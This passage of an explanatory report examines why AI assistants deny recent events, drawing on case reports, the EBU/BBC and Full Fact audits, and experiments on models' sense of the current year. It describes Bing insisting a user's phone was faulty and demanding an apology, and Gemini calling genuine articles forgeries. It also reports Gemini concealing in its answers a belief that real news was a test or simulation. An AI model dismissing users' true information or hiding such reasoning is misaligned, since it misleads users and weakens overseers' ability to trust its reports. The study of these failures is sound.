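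Gemini's reasoning then listed four possible explanations for his statement: he had made a typing error, he sincerely believed it, he was testing the model, or his computer's clock was wrong. It rated a typing error the most likely. The list did not include outdated information in the model itself. In its reply, Gemini cited an "internal system clock" that put the year at 2024, but another user in the thread pointed out that language models have no such clock.

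Other forum users had encountered the same behaviour, and it caused some of them practical problems. One was troubleshooting a company network when the assistant repeatedly attributed the problem to a wrong date in the system, which sent him looking for a fault that did not exist. Another got Gemini to accept that he was writing from the future, along with his information about 2025, but it still treated the present as April 2024.

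One user noticed that the Gemini app gave the correct date while the same model in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, did not. Another explained that the app gives the model tools to look up the date, while AI Studio provides none by default. That would explain why Gemini lacked the date in AI Studio, but not why it contradicted a user who supplied it.

Gemini 3 has mistaken the current date for a future one even when its system prompt stated it. Mowshowitz reports that Alice Blair, who writes a nonfiction newsletter about AI, asked the model to edit an issue, with the date given in the system prompt as 18 November 2025. The model's reasoning treated this date as being in the future, concluded that the newsletter had to be treated as "a purely fictional scenario", and questioned whether OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then in public use, was a real model. Its reply gave her the edits she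 had asked for, with no sign that it had read her reporting as fiction.

Search results did not always remove the doubt either. *Gemini's hypothetical present* (2026), a February blog post, collects the model's reasoning on several ordinary questions. Asked who led the Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth, but only after reasoning that the news reports it retrieved suggested an "alternate reality or satire". Asked about the vice-president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show*, it judged the search results "almost certainly simulated" because they described a world in which Trump had won and Kirk had been assassinated. It concluded that somebody was testing it and planned to answer as though the results were real.

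According to the post, Gemini's final answers were nearly always reasonable, so a tester who read only those would have found little wrong. But when the blogger asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that the user wanted a forecast presented as current news. A model that acted on that interpretation could invent events and report them as fact.

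### Two conjectures about the cause

Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini 3 too heavily on tests. Fine-tuning often includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for answers that score well. If many of the training tasks resemble tests, the model may come to treat any conversation as a test. Blair speculates that this habit also raised the model's scores, which would have given Google little reason to remove it.

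In support, she reports that Gemini often estimated a chance above 99 per cent that it was in a simulated environment. During a casual coding task, it estimated a 10 to 65 per cent chance that it was being evaluated. She had asked for that second estimate, though, and the question itself may have raised it.

A commenter on *Gemini's hypothetical present* proposes a different cause, which is training models to resist prompt injection. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that a model will obey them. Such attacks often work by convincing the model of something strange about its situation, so a model trained to resist them might also resist true information that looks strange, such as an unexpected vice-president.

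Both ideas are conjectures by people outside Google. The company could test the first by giving saved copies of the model from successive stages of training the same search results from after the cutoff, and counting how often they treat the results as a test in their reasoning. If Blair is right, the count should rise as the model trains on more test-like tasks.

Users could run a cruder check by asking the same questions with the date in the prompt set before and then after the model's cutoff. If the model mentioned being tested mainly when given the later date, the unfamiliar date would be triggering the suspicion. In that case, "this is a test" may be only the model's explanation for a date that does not fit, and something else would be causing the disbelief.

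A developer could test the second conjecture by training two copies of a model that differ only in their defences against prompt injection. If the commenter is right, the defended copy should reject more genuine news, especially from web pages fetched by a tool, since attackers plant instructions there. Karpathy saw nearly the opposite when Gemini accepted the search tool's results after rejecting what he told it and the articles he pasted in. But those articles were also outside text, so his case is only weak evidence against the conjecture.

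Another commenter on the same post suggested that Google could teach the model during training that its knowledge will one day be months out of date and that current news will then look surprising. This remedy does not depend on either theory. It would be easy to try, but its success would not show what had caused the disbelief.

### Bing in February 2023

A dispute about the year was among the first widely shared failures of a chatbot connected to a search engine. In February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine, built with OpenAI's technology. About a week later, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) described screenshots in which a user asked when *Avatar: The Way of Water*, a film released two months earlier, was showing in Blackpool.

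Bing answered that the film was not yet showing. It said the release date, 16 December 2022, was in the future because the current date was 12 February 2023. It then said it was very confident that the year was 2022. In the version quoted by Fast Company Middle East, it cited its access to the web, the news and the calendar, and offered to show the user evidence.

When the user replied that his phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone was malfunctioning or had the wrong settings. It also raised the possibility of a virus, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses*. Finally, it told him to admit he was wrong and apologise.

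Bing had stated the correct date in the conversation, and The Decoder notes that it also gave the right date when asked directly. As with Blair's newsletter nearly three years later, the model had the correct date in its context but still failed to work out what year it was.

Microsoft attributed much of Bing's odd behaviour to long conversations. Its post on the first week of testing, *The new Bing & Edge*, explains that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or provoke an unintended tone, and the company restricted how much people could chat with it. Long conversations may explain why Bing became rude, but it made the mistake about the film in its first reply. Knight's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days* reports that Microsoft also admitted Bing struggled with questions that depend on timely data. The company planned to increase the model's grounding,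 the retrieved information on which it bases its answers.

Search tools have since become common, and Anthropic, for one, supplies the current date in the Claude apps. Models have also become more polite about such disagreements. When its user corrected it, Gemini 2.5 replied "That's quite a time jump!" and offered to carry on with the script. By February 2026 Gemini 3 usually left its doubts out of its answers, although three months earlier it had accused Karpathy of forgery.

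### How a model explains away the evidence

In each of these disputes about the date, the model assumed its own idea of the present was correct and looked for a fault in whatever contradicted it. If the year is certainly 2024, a newspaper dated November 2025 must be a forgery, and a more convincing newspaper must be a better forgery. More evidence then suggests a larger supposed deception without making the later date seem more likely. The model treated Karpathy's articles as evidence that he was using generative AI, and Bing treated the phone's calendar as evidence that something was wrong with the phone.

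The same reasoning could have led to the right answer if it had included one more explanation, that time had passed since the model's training ended. People always use a model after its training has ended, so a date later than its cutoff is normal. Gemini's reasoning in February 2026 came close when it listed, among other possibilities, that it might be "a future model with future data". Once a model's reasoning gives that possibility real weight, each new article makes it more likely, whereas forgery would require someone to have faked them all.

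Wired's test shows only the first step of this process, because Wired asked each chatbot a single question and gave it no proof. Even so, ChatGPT and Perplexity both volunteered explanations of how the user had been misled.

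## Audits of deployed assistants

Unlike the case reports, audits count correct answers as well as failures. The main audits of assistants' answers about news have found many outdated answers but few denials, largely because the questions rarely included a claim that an assistant could deny.

### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits with the BBC and released it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. Working in 14 languages, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They used the default settings and opened a new conversation for each question. All four assistants could search the web.

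The questions came from real searches by the public, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the EBU did not pick them for difficulty. Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had better access to current news than usual.

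Then 271 journalists rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had attributed opinions to the broadcaster. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45 per cent had at least one significant problem, though not necessarily a false statement. The most common problem was sourcing, at 31 per cent, which includes answers that gave no links. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, against 30 to 37 per cent for the other three assistants. The four differed much less on accuracy, with significant problems, including misquotations, in 18 to 22 per cent of each assistant's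 answers.

The EBU describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems but gives no separate figure for it. According to its appendix, the journalists found significant factual errors, leaving quotations aside, in 464 answers, or 17 per cent. This is a rough upper limit for seriously outdated answers, because the total should include them along with other mistakes, such as invented facts and wrong numbers.

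The EBU prints three answers that named Francis as the current pope:

| Assistant | Broadcaster | Date | Days since Francis died | Links in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yle (Finland), in Swedish | 28 May 2025 | 37 | A Yle page and Wikipedia's article about Yle |
| Gemini | NOS/NPO (Netherlands) | 29 May 2025 | 38 | None |
| Copilot | NOS/NPO (Netherlands) | 30 May 2025 | 39 | Dutch Wikipedia's article about Francis |

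Some news reports overstated the time between Francis's death and the assistants' answers. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reported that ChatGPT named Francis as pope "several months after his death", but the broadcasters collected all their answers between 24 May and 10 June, about five to seven weeks after he died. The confusion may have arisen because the study came out six months after his death.

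It is unclear how many other answers made the same mistake, but the published figures give a rough upper limit. The EBU lists the six questions that most often led to significant problems other than sourcing, and the six that least often did. The pope question is on neither list, so its rate should lie between 18 and 38 per cent. There were at most 92 answers to the question, so roughly 17 to 35 had such a problem. Naming the wrong pope was only one of the possible problems, so most of the answers were probably right.

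The study also recorded something very close to denial in answers to the question of why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station, instead of eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini told Yle, in Finnish, that no astronauts had been stuck and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that the idea was "a misconception" and listed misinformation among the "Possible Reasons for Your Confusion". The list closely resembles the explanations ChatGPT offered for the supposed rumours about Cheney and Maduro.

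Gemini gave at most 23 of the answers to that question, so at least about one in twelve of its answers denied the event. This figure covers only one question and one assistant, and part of the event may have happened before the training cutoff, since the astronauts launched in June 2024. But the question was among the six with the fewest significant problems overall, so an assistant can evidently deny an event on a topic that it and its competitors usually handle well.

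Perplexity made a related mistake when the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. The assistant found nothing about it on GPB's site and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. GPB's journalists called this a logical error, because a lack of coverage doesn't show whether an event happened. ChatGPT made the same error when it denied that there had been a conclave.

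Across all 3,113 questions, including extra ones that some broadcasters added, the assistants declined to answer only 17 times, or 0.5 per cent. The journalists often complained that the assistants could not express uncertainty.

In the BBC's first study, an assistant also treated a dead person as alive. Nieman Lab reports that in December 2024 ChatGPT named Ismail Haniyeh as part of the Hamas leadership, although he had died in July. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's samples with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent, and the share with significant accuracy problems from 31 to 25 per cent. Both samples were small, at 362 and 237 answers.

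The EBU does not appear to have published a later edition of its study. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July 2026 report on an event in Geneva, still gives the October 2025 figures. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish research organisation repeated the study in Polish and presented similar results in January 2026. The EBU's figures describe products from mid-2025, when free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o. OpenAI had replaced that model with a version of GPT-5 by the time the study came out.

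### How an assistant decides whether to search

All four assistants could have looked up the pope, but whether they did depended on a step that users cannot see. The same step probably explains why ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture when Wired asked about it, but searched the web and answered correctly when the Tow Center repeated the question two days later. Columbia Journalism Review argues that if the training cutoff were the real limit, the answers would have been consistently out of date.

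A live search uses computing power and makes the user wait, so assistants do not run one for every message. The automated decision about whether to search is called routing. A separate program called a classifier can decide, or the language model can do so itself by either writing a search query or replying directly. Columbia Journalism Review reports that routing relies on signals in the question and its context, that companies do not disclose how it works, and that it probably changes constantly.

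The weakness is that the system has to make this decision before it has the news, judging from the message alone whether the answer could have changed. If a model makes that judgement, it relies partly on its outdated stored knowledge. Francis was pope for twelve years, so nearly everything a model has read on the subject suggests that the answer is settled.

The same words can therefore get a current answer one time and an outdated one the next. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a borderline decision can go either way. The company may also have changed the routing between the two attempts, or the system may have responded to a difference in the surrounding conversation. A user who repeats a question and gets a different answer cannot tell which of these happened.

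Wired described the wrong answers as expected behaviour and advised readers to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past. Columbia Journalism Review objects that this makes users responsible for the decision whether to search, which they can neither see nor control. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose whether to search depending on the question, so Columbia Journalism Review calls a failure to search on a plain question about current events a product defect. That seems right for anyone using the ordinary app, but less so for developers who knowingly build on a model without a search tool.

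Inconsistent searching cannot fully explain these errors. Two of the three wrong answers about the pope included web links, so the assistants had apparently retrieved something. Copilot cited an article about Francis and named him as the current pope, but also gave the date of his death. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the kinds of error in the study, the source ChatGPT cited in its answer to Yle contained the correct information. Only Gemini's answer, which had no links, is consistent with a simple failure to search.

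Retrieved pages can also be old. Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, accurately citing a CBC story from 2023. Based on a 2006 article, it told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

### Full Fact's trial

In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing whether newly published corrections change what chatbots tell people. Before publishing a fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models. They asked again once the article was online. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors.

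The published list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after. One entry can cover mistakes by several models, and Full Fact does not give the number of questions or correct answers, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 entries.

Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real, but all three corrected themselves within days of Full Fact publishing its article. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, however, continued to accept a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission, and Grok continued to treat a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real.

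In most of these errors, the models accepted something false rather than denying something true. But Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and did so again after the fact check appeared. The footage had been circulating with a false caption, but that was not a good reason to doubt the fire. The error resembles Gemini's response to Karpathy's newspaper articles, except that the fire was six years old, so the model's training cutoff cannot explain it.

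The entry most like the denials in the case reports concerns Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor of New York on 1 January 2026. Full Fact asked Grok about a false claim that the British prime minister had banned Mamdani from Britain. Grok correctly rejected the claim but invented a remark by Mamdani. Full Fact published an article and asked again. The new article led Grok to drop the remark, but in the same reply Grok gave the outdated answer that Mamdani was not the mayor.

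OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact had tested the models through the API, which OpenAI said was not the typical ChatGPT experience. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the images or videos themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its own website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google retested them.

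These are fair objections to using the 39 errors as a measure of the consumer apps. However, Google's retest is not conclusive, because the company ran it after Full Fact had contacted it. By then the chatbot could find fact checks that had not been published when the reporters first asked. The API results also remain relevant to the many products other companies build on these models.

### How to measure denial

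To measure denial, a tester has to state that somebody has died and record how the assistant responds. Questions such as "Who is the Pope?" cannot measure it. The EBU's toolkit states that the study did not focus on questions with leading or incorrect assumptions. It also splits denial between two headings, out-of-date information and an inappropriate tone that implies the user is wrong or confused, and gives examples of each without counting them.

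Some research on automated fact-checking asks models to judge claims from after their cutoffs, but the results conflict. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports that GPT-4o judged 80 per cent of such claims correctly, compared with 73 per cent of older ones. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports a sharp decline on newer claims. The mix of true and false claims could account for some of the difference. If most claims in a collection are false, a model that rejects everything unfamiliar will score well, but it would also deny every real death after its cutoff.

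A direct test would need to keep those two abilities apart. It could work as follows:

1. Choose several hundred public figures who died after the model's release, so that its weights cannot contain their deaths. Add people who died years before its cutoff, to check that it accepts deaths it should know about. A margin of a few months is not enough, because *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that the measured knowledge of one model, Llama-3.3-70B, ended ten quarters before the developer's stated cutoff.
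2. Include living people of similar age and fame, and report their deaths too. Otherwise an assistant that believes everything would get a perfect score.
3. Mention each death in different ways, such as a passing remark, a plain statement and a question that takes the death for granted. If the assistant denies it, paste in an obituary and see whether it calls the obituary fake.
4. Repeat each message in new conversations, with web search on and off and with and without the current date in the system prompt. Record whether the assistant searched.
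5. Sort the replies into acceptance, an admission that the model cannot confirm the death, denial and disbelief. Have people check a sample of any automatic scoring. In one model's results, Pęzik and colleagues found top marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, and they attribute such scores partly to grading errors.

The record of searches matters because a product's denial rate depends on when it searches as well as on its model. Suppose an assistant searches in a share *s* of conversations, and denies the death in a share *a* of those conversations and a share *b* of the rest. Its overall denial rate is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*. With invented values of 90 per cent for *s*, 2 per cent for *a* and 40 per cent for *b*, the rate is 5.8 per cent. If the company reduces *s* to 70 per cent to save money, the rate rises to 13.4 per cent, although the model has not changed.

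The test would also have to be fairly large. If a tester sees no denials in *n* independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would therefore take about 300 conversations without a denial. These would have to cover many different deaths, because 300 conversations about one pope would mostly measure how the assistant handles that pope's death.

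## Experiments on how models judge what year it is

A model can reject a true report because of its date alone. If the model assumes it is mid-2024, a report that a singer died in March 2025 describes a future event. The model can read the report as a forecast, fiction, a mistake or, as with Karpathy's articles, a forgery. Evidence can make an unlikely event believable, but the model has to revise its estimate of the date before it can accept an event that it places in the future.

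Models can make the same mistake about events from before their cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which the software developer Simon Willison asked Google's image model Nano Banana for the key events of December 2024. The model replied that the date was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

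In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) deliberately led a model to deny events it knew about. They chose 900 wars, battles and other events since 1201 that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. They told the model to act as if its knowledge ended in the year of the event, or up to nine years before it, and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The model answered "No" in 67 to 75 per cent of cases, and in about 90 per cent when it first had to restate its assigned cutoff and recall a relevant fact.

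The researchers counted "No" as the correct answer. But somebody whose knowledge stops in 1789 cannot know what happened in 1795, and could only reply that they had no record of it. The scoring therefore counts the same error that ChatGPT made about the conclave as correct. Because the model was following instructions, the experiment shows only that assuming a date can make a model deny events it knows about. It does not measure how often models do this unprompted.

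### A stated year and an implicit year

Van Adrichem and her colleagues at Stanford University used two methods to test whether models have one consistent idea of the current year.

The first method is to ask the model what year it is. The researchers averaged the model's answers to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" They call this average the "declarative current year", though "stated year" is a simpler name.

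The second experiment uses verb tense to infer what year a model treats as the present, without mentioning the present in the prompt. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities it gave to different verbs as the next word. If "was" and "were" are more probable than "is", "are" and "will", the model is treating 1960 as past; otherwise, it is treating 1960 as present or future. They repeated this for a range of years. The model's implicit year, which they call the associative current year, is the first year for which the present and future verbs were more probable than the past ones.

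They ran the verb test on 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned. On average, the implicit year was about ten months away from the end of the training data. It was one or two years early for eight models, exact for four and a year late for one. Other sentences gave similar results, including some with the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2021".

These results measure a model's implicit year only against the end of its training data. A model whose data ends in December 2023 gets a perfect score if its implicit year is 2023, even though that year is three years out of date for someone using the model in 2026.

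The implicit year seems to come from the grammar of the training text, since people rarely write "in 2023 there was" before 2023. The researchers checked this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is published by its developer, the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 2 is pretrained in two stages on different text. From the first stage to the second, the implicit year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Counts of which verbs appeared with which years in the two sets of text shifted in the same direction.

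Models give a consistent year only after fine-tuning. The smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011 before fine-tuning and varied widely from prompt to prompt. Once fine-tuned, it answered 2023 every time, and the probability it gave to its answer rose from about 6 to 60 per cent.

To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the smaller model on altered conversations. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or above, the copy still consistently gave one year, but it was 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, the copy said the year was 2223. Fine-tuning apparently teaches a model to settle on one answer, and the dates in the example conversations largely determine which one. A developer that reuses old conversations to train a new model may therefore teach it an old year, even if the rest of its training data is recent.

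The two years also seem to depend on different processes inside the model. In the larger OLMo 2 model, the researchers found that a single pattern of internal activity, located at the year in the sentence, controlled the choice of tense. When they copied that pattern from a sentence about one year into a sentence about another, the tense usually changed to match the first year. They found no similarly consistent location for the stated year.

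### What a date in the system prompt changes

If a model has two separate estimates of the year, a developer may correct one without changing the other. Van Adrichem's team tried three ways of changing the smaller OLMo 2 model's estimate: a sentence in the system prompt, fine-tuning on conversations with shifted dates, and direct edits to the weights.

The system prompt read "The current year is", followed by a target year between 1900 and 2250. A copy of the model that had seen such a sentence during fine-tuning gave the target as the current year in 94.6 per cent of 351 cases. Its implicit year matched the target in 1.7 per cent. Newer and larger models showed a similar gap, though its size varied:

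| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Implicit year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Fine-tuning on shifted dates changed the stated year but made the implicit year match the target exactly in only one of eight attempts. Edits to the weights could change either year, but not both. Edits aimed at the implicit year brought it within six years of all eight targets and left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

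The figure of 1.7 per cent probably understates how useful the system prompt is, because most of the targets were decades or centuries away, whereas a developer usually needs to move a model forward by a year or two. Van Adrichem and colleagues give detailed results for eight targets, and the nearest one in the future was 2029. The system prompt moved the implicit year to 2029, although the model's choice of tenses across all the years still fitted the new date poorly. One target in one small model is too little to show how well a realistic date would work.

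Including the date in the system prompt is still worthwhile, because it takes almost no effort and many models will then give the right year when asked. But a model may not apply the date to anything else. Gemini 3 treated Alice Blair's newsletter as fiction even though its system prompt had the correct date.

*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested whether a date helps a model use newer facts it has already learned. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which changed the province in many addresses. At least 20 of the 67 models tested knew about the reform, since they usually gave the new province when the question mentioned it. But when a question used an old address and gave no date, 14 of those 20 named only the new province at most 11 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did better, giving 41 correct answers out of 80. Opening the question with "As of" and a recent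 date raised the share of correct answers to as much as 100 per cent.

Phan and Nguyen found that, for most models, putting today's date in the question worked better than putting it in the system prompt. With the date in the system prompt and step-by-step reasoning turned off, ten of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 per cent of their answers. With reasoning on and an "As of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone.

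Phan and Nguyen planned the comparison of positions only after seeing earlier results, and ran it once on 80 addresses. The questions also named districts that the reform had abolished, which may have steered the models toward the old map. Still, the results suggest that developers should not rely on a single line giving the date at the top of a conversation, and that repeating the date beside the user's message may help. The date can help less with a death after the cutoff, because the model has no newer fact to retrieve and the date shows only that time has passed.

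### Why the newest facts are the weakest

Van Adrichem's team also tried to work out the year implied by models' answers about 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, the latest winner of the Nobel Peace Prize and the prime minister of the United Kingdom. A model that names Pyeongchang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics is answering as if the year were between 2018 and 2021. The team asked the two OLMo 2 models about each fact in three ways.

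The base models gave an answer that was current at their 2023 cutoff only 4 per cent of the time. They gave an older answer that had once been correct 81 per cent of the time, and named somebody or something that had never held the title 15 per cent of the time. They never declined to answer. The fine-tuned versions declined 54 per cent of the time and invented an answer 5 per cent of the time, and the researchers report that 25 per cent of their answers were current.

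Outdated knowledge may not explain all of the 81 per cent. A base model continues text, and the words "The most recent Winter Olympics was held in the city of" could come from an article written in any year. A model that names an old host may be correctly continuing an old article. But the same models had implicit years of 2023 and 2024, so a model can use verbs that fit a recent year and still give facts that are years out of date.

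One reason for the lag is that people keep writing about an event online for years. If websites publish 1,000 pages about a singer's death in the first month and 100 more in every month after that, a developer who collects the web after one month gets 1,000 pages, while one who collects it after three years gets 4,500. The later pages include biographies, anniversary articles and lists that mention the death in passing. Training data therefore contains relatively few pages about the last months before a cutoff, even when the developer collects every page that exists at the time.

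Newly collected data also contains many old pages. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) took monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which versions a model predicted best. RedPajama 7B's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model predicted versions from mid-2019 best. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from before 2023, and much of that was in slightly different copies of articles in general collections of web pages.

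Repetition in the training data seems to affect which version of a Wikipedia article a model learns best. Several older models trained on the Pile, a collection that contained three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and they predicted the March 2020 versions best. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained on the Pile without those repeats, the version it predicted best was earlier and stood out less. Developers could probably strengthen a model's knowledge of recent months by repeating recent text, but this would not supply articles that nobody has written yet.

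The effect also appears in tests on news. *NeoQA* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on weekly news quizzes fell sharply around March 2023, nine months before its reported cutoff of December 2023.

### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

*LLMLagBench*, the test of 1,713 dated news questions, can be used to compare such gaps across models. Its statistical procedure divides a model's scores into periods with different averages, adding another division only if the better fit outweighs a penalty. It can therefore find several drops in one model's scores, which Pęzik and colleagues call partial cutoffs.

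| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
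| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | None given | 2023 | August 2022, February 2023, June 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped early, from 1.25 out of 2 to 0.93. Greater caution may partly explain this, because the share of questions it declined rose from 29 to 47 per cent. Grok 4 had no early drop and averaged 1.67 until November 2024, so the questions from 2023 and 2024 cannot have been too hard for every model.

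The final drop came six months before the cutoff that Moonshot AI had stated for Kimi K2, and three months before the stated cutoffs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Thin coverage of the last months would produce this pattern. A gradual decline could also appear as two drops close together, as in Grok 4, because the procedure looks for sudden changes.

These dates depend on how they are measured, since *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* put the end of Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge much earlier. Both a developer's stated date and any single measurement of it are therefore uncertain.

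Models that are wrong about their own cutoffs often give a date that is too early. GPT-OSS-120B, its smaller version GPT-OSS-20B and OpenChat 3.5 all gave September 2021, the stated cutoff of OpenAI's much older GPT-3.5. They probably learned the date from text written by or about earlier chatbots. A model that uses such a date to work out the present will place itself years in the past, even if it knows about much later events.

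### From a wrong year to a denied death

These experiments measured what models assume about time and how recent their knowledge is. None tested how a model responds when a user says that somebody has died. Getting the year wrong could explain the denials in Karpathy's exchange and the doubts in Gemini's reasoning, but it does not explain every case, since ChatGPT had the right month when it denied that Leo XIV existed.

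People also tend to mention a death without giving the year. Van Adrichem's team tried a version of the verb test that named an event instead of a year, with openings such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those Games took place in 2026, after the models' cutoff, but the models still favoured the past tense. Most sentences that open this way were probably written after the event. A model's wrong idea of the year may therefore matter less when a user says a singer has died than when she pastes in a dated obituary.

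Researchers could use the altered copies of OLMo 2 to test whether the implicit year causes denials. They could tell one copy with a later stated year, one with a later implicit year and one with neither about recent deaths, and include the date in half the messages. If so, the copy with the later implicit year should deny fewer of the dated reports than the others. As in an audit, the researchers would also need to include false reports about living people. The copies in the study are very small models, so a convincing test would need a larger one.

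## Experiments on how models weigh what they are told against what they remember

A model that has the right date can still reject an obituary. When the user pastes in the report of Elsa Varnholt's death, it conflicts with the model's stored knowledge that the singer is alive, and the reply depends on which of the two the model follows. Researchers have run many experiments on knowledge conflicts, but most test a different kind of disagreement.

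Suppose the obituary also says Varnholt was born in Oslo, while the model learned from hundreds of articles that it was Bergen. A birthplace doesn't change, so one of the two claims must be wrong, and the number of articles is a fair reason to prefer Bergen. But those articles were all published before Varnholt died, so their number is no reason to doubt the death. A model that handles both disagreements the same way mistakes the news of the death for an error.

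In a typical experiment, researchers pick a question the model can answer, give it a passage containing a wrong answer, and count how often it follows the passage. A model that keeps to its own answer scores well. If it does the same when given an obituary for someone it remembers as alive, it denies the death, so a good score on such a test doesn't mean the model will respond correctly to news.

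### Early studies and facts that change

*ClashEval*, a 2024 study that Lai and Huang describe in *FutureBench* (2026), found that models were less likely to follow a passage the more confident they had been in their own answers and the further the passage strayed from the truth. Both findings count against a report of a famous person's death, because the model's training data contains a great deal about the person and the change from alive to dead cannot be small.

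Two other studies from that year tested whether models more readily revise facts that can change, and they reached opposite conclusions. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) found that a passage shifted models' answers most easily when the fact never changes. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found that changeable facts, such as who is president of a country, were easier to update.

In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tried the *DYNAMICQA* and *MuLan* methods on each other's questions, and traced much of the disagreement between the two studies to the questions. *DYNAMICQA* used the number of Wikipedia edits to decide which facts change, so it could count a film's director as a changing fact. On the *MuLan* questions, even *DYNAMICQA*'s measure showed larger shifts for changing facts than for fixed ones (7.1 against 6.0 for Llama 2). *MuLan*'s measure gave mixed results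 on the *DYNAMICQA* questions.

Models therefore seem to have some ability to tell which facts can change, which should help them accept a new president or pope. It may help less with a death, because a person dies only once, after decades in which nothing the model reads suggests that the change is coming. Both studies also used substituted answers rather than real news, and *MuLan* introduced each one with "Imagine that", which is an instruction to suppose something rather than believe it.

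A model sometimes answers with an outdated fact even though it has also stored the newer one and can produce it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that putting a date in front of the question recovered the newer fact in 61 to 81 per cent of such cases. This kind of conflict could arise over a death in the last months of the training data, which are thinly covered, but not over a death after the cutoff.

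### Real events from after the cutoff

No published experiment appears to directly test how models respond to reports of deaths that occurred after their training cutoffs. The closest is *FutureBench*, for which Lai and Huang collected 1,802 questions about events between November 2024 and April 2026, all after the cutoffs of the six models they tested. Without help, the models answered between 1.3 and 10 per cent of the questions correctly.

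For each question, Lai and Huang had Gemini 3 Flash write two passages of similar length in the style of news reports, one supporting the true answer and the other a false one. The basic prompt told the model being tested to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they conflicted. A model that could not answer had to reply with a fixed phrase. A second prompt told the model to check first whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and to treat it as the main basis for its answer.

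| Model | Right answer from a true passage | Planted answer from a false passage | Right answer from a true passage, when told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
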